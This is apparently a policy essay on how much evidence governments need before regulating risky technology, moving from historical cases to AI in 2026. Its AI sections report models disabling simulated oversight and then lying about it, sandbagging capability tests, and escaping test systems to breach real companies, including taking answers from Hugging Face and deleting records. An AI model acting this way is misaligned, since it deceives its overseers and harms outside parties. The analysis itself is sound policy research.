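In February 1975 scientists from many countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They had almost no data on the risks, and Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, gave "this ignorance" as their reason for caution. The meeting agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk, on four levels. At the lowest level, staff wore laboratory coats and did not eat or drink at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on the way out and used only microbes that tests had shown could not grow outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying the genes for toxins, had to wait. Berg and colleagues described the matching of experiments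 to levels as interim and wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on this model in June 1976. They were not law, but the NIH funded most of the research and could withhold that funding, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The guidelines included a procedure for amending them.

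The NIH loosened its rules on recombinant DNA research in December 1978 and suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. By then scientists largely agreed that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was safe, but that was not the only reason for the change. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, describe how European biologists pressed for looser rules and approved an experiment that American scientists could do only in the most secure laboratories, which raised fears that the United States would fall behind. A European study of the risks found that no recombinant molecule carrying a mouse virus's DNA was as infective as the virus's own DNA, but its results arrived after the NIH had acted.

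Twenty years after Asilomar, Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments without incident and that most of the work was unregulated. Both had helped organise the meeting, so they were judging their own decision. Still, nobody has documented the epidemic they feared.

### Blinding lasers and human cloning

The harm from blinding lasers was much easier to predict. The eye focuses a laser beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, so a beam too weak to burn skin can permanently blind someone. Doctors knew this from animal experiments and from accidents with military rangefinders. By 1995 the American military was developing a rifle-mounted laser to use against enemy soldiers' eyes and optical sights, and a Chinese company was advertising a portable one. The Red Cross had spent several years gathering medical evidence and campaigning for a ban.

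In October 1995 governments agreed on a protocol that bans the use or transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It still allows rangefinders, target markers and lasers that dazzle people temporarily. More than 100 countries have joined, and no army is known to have made blinding lasers a regular weapon.

The danger of human cloning was also well understood. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. It had taken them 277 attempts to get one lamb, and other animal clones often died before or soon after birth. Anyone trying the same method on people would have expected many miscarriages and sick babies. In January 1998 nineteen European countries signed a treaty against cloning human beings.

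British ministers believed that a 1990 Act on embryos already covered cloning, but in November 2001 a judge ruled that the Act's definition of an embryo left clones out. Parliament passed a new ban on cloning babies within three weeks. In 2003 the House of Lords decided that the old Act had covered clones all along. The new law hadn't been needed to close that gap, but it did little harm because almost nobody in Britain wanted to clone a baby.

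Congress never banned human cloning, although most of its members opposed cloning babies. They disagreed over whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well, and a bill to ban both failed in the Senate. Nobody has shown that a cloned person has been born anywhere.

### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms that destroy ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the radiation that causes skin cancer. Other chemists confirmed the main reactions in the laboratory, but estimates of the eventual ozone loss kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put it at about 16 per cent in 1979 and at 2 to 4 per cent in 1984.

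Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, when the official estimate of ozone loss was falling and no victims had been identified. The convention was a process rule that obliged them to share research and information but not to cut CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent, which no model had predicted.

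The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and required its members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international politics, treats the ozone hole as the shock that made the protocol possible. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that delegates never discussed Antarctica, because scientists had not yet explained the hole, and worked from the global models instead. Aircraft measurements tied the hole to chlorine only after the delegates had signed. The hole could still have influenced the governments that sent them.

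Governments then tightened the protocol as the evidence improved, and they have since cut ozone-depleting chemicals by about 98 per cent from 1990 levels.

### How little evidence have courts accepted?

In these four cases, governments chose how much evidence to require, but when companies sue, judges set a minimum. Three rulings on chemicals and antibiotics show roughly what that minimum is, though American courts apply stricter tests to limits on speech.

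The American case that required the least evidence concerned leaded petrol. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol over five years. Lead was a known poison, and cars emitted about 90 per cent of the lead in the air, but people also absorbed it from food and old paint, so nobody could isolate the harm done by petrol. The manufacturers said the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least that harm was probable.

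In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments by five votes to four. The judges reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it then misses, so a law about danger allows action before any injury. Much as Feinberg did, they held that a small risk of a great harm can be enough to justify regulation. They also accepted many inconclusive studies that pointed the same way in place of a single decisive one.

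The same Act set a higher threshold for national air standards, requiring the EPA to find an actual "adverse effect" on health before listing a pollutant. The judges thought this reasonable because a listing forced every state to meet the standards whatever the cost. The EPA's caution about petrol proved right. Between 1976 and 1980, as Americans used less leaded petrol, the average amount of lead in their blood fell by more than a third.

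The U.S. Supreme Court asked for more evidence in 1980, in a case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia at high doses. The federal workplace safety agency had cut the legal limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1 without finding that workers were dying at 10 parts. Its policy was to presume that no dose of a cancer-causing substance is safe and to set the lowest limit that industry could manage. The Court struck down the new limit, though no majority agreed on the reasons. Four justices said that "safe" does not mean free of risk and that the agency first had to find a significant risk.

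Three of the four justices said, for example, that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour. They added that the agency need not wait for deaths or reach scientific certainty, and that it could lean towards overprotection if reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

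One industry witness had estimated at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which falls between one in a thousand and one in a billion. The agency later estimated 95 extra deaths per 1,000 workers exposed at the old limit throughout their careers. The two figures assume different exposures, but the second was far above an acceptable risk, and in 1987 the agency brought back the limit of 1 part per million. The researchers William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated that the nine-year delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths from leukaemia.

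In Europe the leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers had long fed animals small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. Danish scientists warned that bacteria could become resistant to one of these, virginiamycin, and that the resistance could spread to people and make a related drug ineffective for them. The European Union's scientific committee on animal nutrition thought the evidence was too weak for a ban. In 1998 the Council, which represents national governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics anyway.

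The court upheld the ban. The judges ruled that governments need not wait until a risk is fully apparent but cannot act on "mere conjecture" or aim for zero risk, according to the press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). They also rejected a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", in a passage quoted in Segnana's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002). A government must get as thorough a scientific assessment as it can in the time available. It may then overrule its scientists, because they have no political responsibility, but its reasons must be of the same scientific standard as theirs. The Council's case was stronger because antibiotic resistance is nearly irreversible and because the Council had described the ban as an interim measure open to review.

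The two American rulings were about what Congress had allowed an agency to do, so legislators can change how much evidence an agency needs by changing the wording of the law. An agency that may act when an AI model "endangers" the public needs less evidence than one that must show an "adverse effect". The wording matters more now than it did in 1976, when the D.C. Circuit deferred to the EPA's reading of the Act, because the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies in that way. The Pfizer ruling binds European lawmakers directly. They could probably defend a rule based on tests of what a model can do, but not one based only on speculation about what a future model might do.

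### Does AI resemble the early successes?

Four features recur in the early rules: people understood how the harm would happen, the rule had a narrow target, it took away little of value, and lawmakers could change it.

| Case | Understanding of the harm | Target | What people gave up | Changing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Poor | Experiments, graded by risk | Time, money, a few postponed experiments | Loosened after 30 months |
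| Blinding lasers | Good | Lasers designed to blind | One kind of weapon | Needs a new agreement |
| Human cloning | Good, from animals | Cloned babies | Almost nothing | Needs a new law or treaty |
| Ozone | Good on causes, poor on size | A short list of chemicals | Useful products, until substitutes arrived | Tightened repeatedly |

The only feature that every case in the table shares is a narrow target. The scientists at Asilomar did not know whether their bacteria could hurt anyone, so they chose precautions that were easy to relax. The bans on blinding lasers and human cloning were nearly permanent from the start, but the injuries they were meant to prevent were well understood, and the bans burdened almost nobody.

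A rule against AI help with making a pathogen more contagious also fits this pattern fairly well, and it comes close to meeting Gardiner's conditions for precaution. Each step towards the harm is familiar, though nobody knows how much a model adds. Deciding what to ban is harder than with lasers, because some of the same knowledge helps people make vaccines. A general limit on how capable models may become fits badly, since it would be more like banning all lasers and researchers disagree about how an AI system might escape human control.

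Lawmakers could make an AI rule as easy to relax as the NIH guidelines, but it would be harder to enforce. The NIH controlled funding for the scientists it regulated, whereas the largest AI developers finance themselves. The history of the guidelines also suggests that countries afraid of falling behind may loosen AI rules whether or not the evidence supports it.

### Was the harm prevented, or was it never coming?

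When no harm occurs after an early rule, the rule may have prevented it, or there may have been no harm to prevent. The record looks the same in both cases, so supporters can call each year without harm a success and opponents can call it proof that the rule was unnecessary.

Researchers can sometimes tell whether a rule prevented harm or was unnecessary by measuring a step on the way to the harm. Scientists saw chlorine build up in the stratosphere and ozone disappear, then saw chlorine decline as countries gave up CFCs, so the Montreal Protocol clearly prevented some harm. Governments can also relax a rule and check whether harm follows, as they did with recombinant DNA. Most experiments stayed safe under lighter precautions, which suggests that the original ones were stricter than necessary for that work. This is much weaker evidence about experiments with the most dangerous organisms,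 which never became routine.

Human cloning allows only a weak comparison between countries with and without a ban. The United States has no federal ban and no known cloned babies, so bans may not be why other countries have none. But some states forbid cloning, and the Food and Drug Administration has said it would need to approve any attempt. Blinding lasers offer no such comparison, and armies may have lost interest in them once they had lasers that only dazzle.

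The choice of cases also makes early rules look more successful than they were, because people remember the ones that seem to have worked. In 1899 governments at The Hague agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poison gas, before any army had used such weapons on a large scale. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and Germany argued that cylinders were not projectiles. The ban's narrow wording had made it easy to accept, but also easy to evade. People also forget precautions that proved unnecessary. Cassata and de Chadarevian describe a high-security laboratory that European governments built in Heidelberg for recombinant DNA, which the relaxed guidelines soon made obsolete.

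### When did a near-disaster lead to a treaty?

People who doubt that governments will act in advance often hope for a "warning shot", an event short of a global catastrophe but frightening enough to prompt action. The Option Space compared several frightening events and found that fear alone was rarely enough to prompt action.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes. American regulators changed their rules on training and emergency planning, and the industry set up a body to inspect its own plants. Other countries studied the accident, but no treaty followed, because the harm stayed within one country and American officials could correct the failures themselves.

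The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and its fallout crossed much of Europe. The Soviet government kept quiet until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months governments had adopted two treaties, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on providing help after an accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency could draft them quickly because the Soviet Union was already a member and the agency's experts had written voluntary guidelines on both subjects after Three Mile Island. Neither treaty closed a reactor or set a safety standard. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same severity rating but led only to a non-binding plan, perhaps partly because the notification treaty already existed.

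The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is the clearest example of a near-disaster that led to a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. They had been discussing a test ban for years before the crisis. COVID-19 killed millions, yet the pandemic treaty took more than three years to negotiate, and the United States stayed out.

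From such cases, The Option Space draws five conditions that make a treaty more likely:

- an international body with technical expertise already exists;
- the cause is clear;
- the harm crosses borders;
- the main powers have reasons to cooperate;
- a workable remedy is ready.

The list is based on a handful of well-known events, and its conditions overlap. The newsletter calls it a rough map, not a predictive model. Still, AI would meet few of the conditions today. A model's mistake can spread across borders in minutes, but investigators may be unable to tell whether the model, the company using it or an attacker caused the damage. No international body has the nuclear agency's combination of expertise and trust, and the United States and China are competitors.

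Governments could draft some rules now, before an accident, such as a duty to notify other countries when an AI system causes serious damage abroad. That duty would be the closest equivalent of the first Chernobyl treaty, and little would be lost if the accident never came.

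## What evidence can stand in for incidents at the AI frontier?

A government that wants to make AI rules before a disaster happens needs other evidence of danger. The disasters it fears most are a biological or chemical attack, a large-scale cyberattack and humans losing control of an AI system. The table sorts the findings from Bengio and colleagues' review of research published before December 2025 and adds what AI companies disclosed in 2026.

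| Feared harm | Shown | Partly shown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical attack | Models match or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge | Models help novices with harmless stand-in tasks | Whether that help would get a novice past the practical obstacles |
| Large-scale cyberattack | Criminals and states use AI; models have broken into real companies during tests | AI makes attacks faster and more numerous | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
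| Loss of control | In laboratories, models have disabled simulated oversight | Models acted recklessly on real systems | Whether such behaviour could grow into something nobody can stop |

### Capability tests and studies of novices

Capability tests compare a model's answers with those of experts. In one test that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of specialists at finding faults in virology laboratory procedures. Such a score shows that the model has the knowledge, including some that people usually learn only by working in a lab, but not that a novice could use it, because they would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill.

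Tests can overstate a model's abilities if it saw the questions during training, or understate them if the testers fail to draw out everything it can do. Outside groups have reportedly got better hacking results from some models than pre-release tests did.

Studies that give an AI model to novices come closer to the real question, but small ones are poor evidence that a model is safe. Suppose 20 novices use a model and 20 others use only the internet, and six in the first group complete a task but only two in the second. The model may have tripled the success rate, but if it made no difference, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance nearly one time in four. The researchers would therefore report no statistically significant effect.

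The stand-in tasks are another weakness, because growing harmless bacteria is not the same as making a weapon. Researchers also tend to assess one AI system at a time, although an attacker could combine several. They have studied chemical weapons less than biological ones.

Some people try to misuse models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An attempt is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show that the model would have brought anyone closer to a weapon.

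### Laboratory demonstrations of misbehaviour

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues say this would require a system that has sufficient abilities, tends to use them against people's intentions, and has enough access to do harm. The evidence on that tendency comes mostly from staged experiments. In one, a model told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. In others, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

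Sceptics can fairly object that researchers set up these situations to provoke misbehaviour, and that the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. But good behaviour in a laboratory is also weak evidence, because models increasingly recognise tests. During one evaluation, o3 wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a test and that perhaps it should do badly on purpose so the company would deploy it.

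The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) concludes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) will follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating.

Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, partly because they lost track of long tasks. That judgment is less reassuring now that Anthropic's models have kept working for 10 to 34 hours in hacking tests that went wrong in 2026.

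### Cyberattacks are no longer hypothetical

When Bengio and colleagues wrote, nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete cyberattack in the real world, and people still directed attacks that used AI. The nearest case was an attack that Anthropic thwarted in 2025 and called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025).

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype could hack, with both set to refuse less than usual. The models escaped an isolated test system through a previously unknown software flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and took them from its database. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI wrote that abilities seen in testing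 "do apply in real-world settings".

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. A later search found a fourth incident. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but the test system, built by the company Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake.

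Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August. Irregular had run that test too and called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported that Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test and the model took unauthorised actions.

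Cyberattacks involving AI have already happened. IBM, which sells security services, reports that one in four malicious data breaches in its 2026 study involved AI, 56 per cent more than the year before. The known breaches did limited damage, so a catastrophic cyberattack by AI remains a prediction. There has not yet been an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack with biological or chemical weapons. Nor has there been a full loss of control, since the companies could shut down the models that broke out.

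The breaches also offer a rare chance to check the evidence used in place of incidents. Capability tests had shown that models were becoming good at hacking, and the breaches confirmed it. Tests of behaviour did worse. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

### Expert forecasts and analogies

Forecasts are easy to collect but hard to check. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The rounds help correct careless judgements, but experts can agree and still be wrong, particularly about events none of them has seen. Forecasts also go out of date. For example, the 2019 London workshop on future crime underrated AI-driven cyberattacks.

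Analogies with other technologies are weaker still, because people can pick one to suit their conclusion, such as recombinant DNA if they expect fears about AI to fade or CFCs if they expect those fears to prove right. Analogies are more useful when they point to a method worth borrowing, such as the one nuclear regulators use to learn from accidents that did not happen.

### How the nuclear regulator grades near misses

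The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Its analysts study events at power plants that ended safely and calculate how close each came to severely damaging the reactor core. They match the failures that occurred to accident sequences in a risk model of the plant, then work out the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed as well (NRC 1999).

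Suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant's outside power. In this invented example, the core is damaged only if both emergency generators fail, at 1 chance in 100 each, and the crew then fails to restore power in time, at 1 chance in 10. If the failures are independent, the conditional chance of core damage is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 100,000. If one generator was already out for repair, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. Both storms end without harm, but core damage was 100 times more likely in the second.

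The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In the example, the first storm is a precursor and the second is a significant precursor.

The programme also grades equipment faults that occurred when nothing else went wrong. Analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Suppose the generator was broken for a month in which the chance of losing outside power was 1 in 200. The chance of core damage that month would rise from 1 in 20 million to 1 in 200,000. The increase is about 5 in a million, so the fault counts as a precursor even though the plant never lost outside power.

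Precursors are common enough to learn from, and significant ones are rare. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that in the 2013 fiscal year the NRC's software put 17 candidate events above the 1-in-a-million threshold and 27 below it. The NRC counted 138 precursors in a review of one decade. The last significant one dated from 2002, when inspectors found serious faults at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The agency once aimed for no more than one significant precursor a year, and later for none. It also uses the results to check whether its risk models predict the right kinds of accident, which it could not do by waiting for meltdowns.

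### What an AI version would need

The NRC grades every event by how close it came to core damage, which can lead to disaster but did not at Three Mile Island. An AI regulator would need a similar endpoint for each feared harm. For loss of control, the endpoint might be a model running on computers that its developer cannot switch off.

The regulator would also need to know which safeguards stand between an event and that endpoint, and how often each one fails. AI has an advantage over nuclear power here, because researchers can repeatedly restart a model from an earlier point in its records and see what it does next, while nobody can rerun a fire at a power plant. Anthropic did this after the breaches. One of its models had stopped attacking when it identified the target as real, but it continued in most reruns, so the fact that it stopped may have been luck.

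In a simulated copy of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. These rates may not hold in the real world. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

Nobody has such figures for the other safeguards, so a grade would depend on guesses and would not help a legislator much. Suppose outside defences fail to stop a loose model 1 time in 100, and a model they miss causes a catastrophe 1 time in 1,000. With the 80 per cent figure, the chance of catastrophe is 8 in a million, an ordinary precursor by the NRC's standard. If both guesses are ten times too low, the chance is 8 in 10,000, just short of a significant one.

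Even a good risk model would be useless without reports of events to put into it. Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two victims it initially reached had noticed nothing. Its first search missed an incident from January. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of what AI researchers agree on, asks policymakers to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

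Someone other than the developer should do the grading. In July Anthropic thought the breaches were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' behaviour, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that the real internet was a simulation. By September it concluded that the models were biased towards believing this and had acted recklessly. It has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to investigate. Grades would also become obsolete as new models came out, which is much less of a problem with reactors that run for decades.

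### The five tests applied to 2026

Two other events of 2026 had no known victims. In April, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, giving it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. A June review by the research group Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

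The breaches were serious for the victims but not on the scale people fear. In one, Claude copied user data and deleted records. In another, software it published ran on 15 outside systems before the host removed it about an hour later. The cryptographic weaknesses have hurt nobody so far but could matter far more, since much of the internet relies on the same few algorithms.

How often these incidents happen depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic first found six harmful runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about 1 in 23,500. After the wider search, the total was seven among roughly 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 69 million, but most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. The most useful denominator would be the number of hacking tests that had a live internet connection. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta also share a cause,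 so they are closer to one repeated mistake than to several independent warnings.

The case evidence is unusually good because the companies have records of almost everything the models did. But the companies also decide what to publish, and Meta has published much less than Anthropic. Outside records are patchy. The OECD's monitor has two entries for the Meta breach, both with summaries written by AI. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred, while *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the victim's systems.

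Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive about an "autonomous attack" and asked who had authorised the reduced safeguards. Irregular denied any "sandbox escape". Both descriptions can be accurate, since the model attacked without human direction but did not have to break out of a sandbox.

Existing law covers the breaches badly. Hacking laws in the United States and Britain target people who deliberately enter a computer without permission, and nobody at these companies meant to enter an outsider's system. Victims might sue for negligence. Leaving aside any duty to report a breach, the clearest gap is in prevention, because hacking law does not require developers to isolate a model before testing its hacking ability.

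### An export order based on a capability claim

The US government restricted a frontier model in June 2026, before any of these breaches became public. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards and gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own staff, could use either one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

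The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so the public knows the evidence behind it only from Anthropic and the press. The main evidence was a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic says the researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, according to Fortune (2026).

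Albergotti (2026) reported that a second reason for the White House's export limits on Anthropic was a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. According to Fortune (2026), the evidence was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter.

The two sides also disagree about how much the government explained. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company says it got 90 minutes' notice of a "national security threat" and no details.

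The government's case was weak on marginal risk. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's tests showed less capable models could produce the same results, and that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic had an obvious interest in its test results, but anyone with access to the weaker models could check them.

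A temporary order can rest on less evidence than a permanent one, and a few days' delay could have been harmful if Fable 5 had given attackers a new ability. These reasons would justify a short suspension while experts repeated Amazon's test on other models, but not withholding details from the company that had to fix the problem, if Anthropic's account is right.

The government withdrew the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and had promised the government early access to future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but it defined no criteria for doing so. In August five senators asked the administration what standards it applies and how it will distinguish an isolated safeguard failure from an ability that creates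 an unacceptable risk.

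## Should rules wait for evidence or be used to gather it?

In 2024, California politicians began arguing over how much evidence a government needs before regulating frontier models. In 2025, they passed a law meant mainly to produce that evidence.

### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, combined process rules with a substantive one. It covered models that took a very large amount of computing power and more than $100 million to train. The process rules would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. The substantive rule would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties.

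*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of California's members of Congress, including Representative Zoe Lofgren, took the unusual step of weighing in on a state bill. They wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it sorted models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. He wanted a policy based on "empirical evidence and science", but he did not ask for proof of harm first. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quotes him as saying "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

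In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, seventeen researchers asked that year for strong evidence before "highly committal" rules and set four milestones: a list of the ways AI could cause harm, research on the marginal risk of each, a list of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to conditions. Transformer replied to such calls that nobody wants direct evidence of a catastrophe, because getting it would mean living through one.

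### Why the evidence may be skewed

Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that the milestones were too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had reached them. For instance, a public database of AI risks already existed when the 2024 paper came out, and it arguably met the first milestone.

Their larger argument was that the evidence reaching legislators is a biased sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure. A developer can easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but subtler prejudice in its choice of words survives the training, so a legislator who saw only the simple tests might think the problem was solved. Researchers also come from only a few countries, and fairness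 researchers in the West tend to focus on race and gender and may miss caste.

Industry pays for much of the research too. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. The 2024 paper did not list ties that five of its seventeen authors had to AI companies.

Casper and colleagues compare the calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence" that smoking was harmful. S. J. Green, who had run research at British American Tobacco, later broke with the company and wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

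The comparison with smoking shows that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but it doesn't show that the critics of SB 1047 were using it as one. By 1965 doctors had counted many deaths from smoking, while the critics of SB 1047 were disputing a prediction. The point about disclosure is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If only a company knows how its model misbehaved, outsiders can wait for years without learning more.

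Some evidence also suggests that companies do not overwhelm regulators with their own research. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* covers 2,664 comments on 40 federal consultations about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. But the study only measured submitted comments, so it cannot show what companies kept to themselves or how their funding shaped the research that others cited.

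### Process rules as a way to gather evidence

Because Casper and colleagues see weak evidence as a reason to adopt process rules, they propose fifteen such measures, all of which a government could pass without deciding which AI risks are real. The list includes incident reporting, whistleblower protection and registration of frontier models, even ones that a developer doesn't plan to release. Developers would also have to:

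- assess the risks and have an independent party do the same;
- report regularly on how people use their models and with what effects;
- document how they would shut a model down.

Another measure would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. By the authors' count in early 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen measures and the United States only one, a government institute for AI. No government they examined had adopted the court comparison.

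That comparison is meant to change how companies behave. At present a company has a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in a lawsuit. If the law requires this documentation and outsiders can read it, a careless company will look bad beside its rivals.

### The two sides move closer

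After the veto, Newsom asked for the California report, which Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025. They recommended rules that generate evidence, because so little was public. On a 2024 index of openness, major developers averaged 31 per cent for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for disclosing their models' effects on society. The recommendations included publishing safety practices and test results, protecting whistleblowers and reporting harmful incidents. The report also recommended legal protection for outside researchers, since many companies' terms of service let them ban people who test a model's safeguards. It discusses the tobacco and oil industries' suppression of evidence, but explicitly does not assume that AI companies have the same motives.

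In July 2025, all seventeen researchers from the 2024 paper and three leaders of the California report urged governments to require much the same disclosures, this time listing their company roles.

Their position had changed less than this suggests. The 2024 paper had called for a registry and incident reporting, though it did not specify what regulators should do about either. The 2025 recommendations omitted registration and the court comparison. Casper and colleagues had never claimed that weak evidence was enough for a substantive rule. By mid-2025 both camps supported process rules, but neither had settled how much evidence a ban like the one in SB 1047 would need.

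### Three state laws and a European duty

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, a year after vetoing the first. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented it as building on the report. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of any risk assessments of models they use internally.

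SB 53 does not forbid the release of any model. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, so the law includes a version of the marginal risk test.

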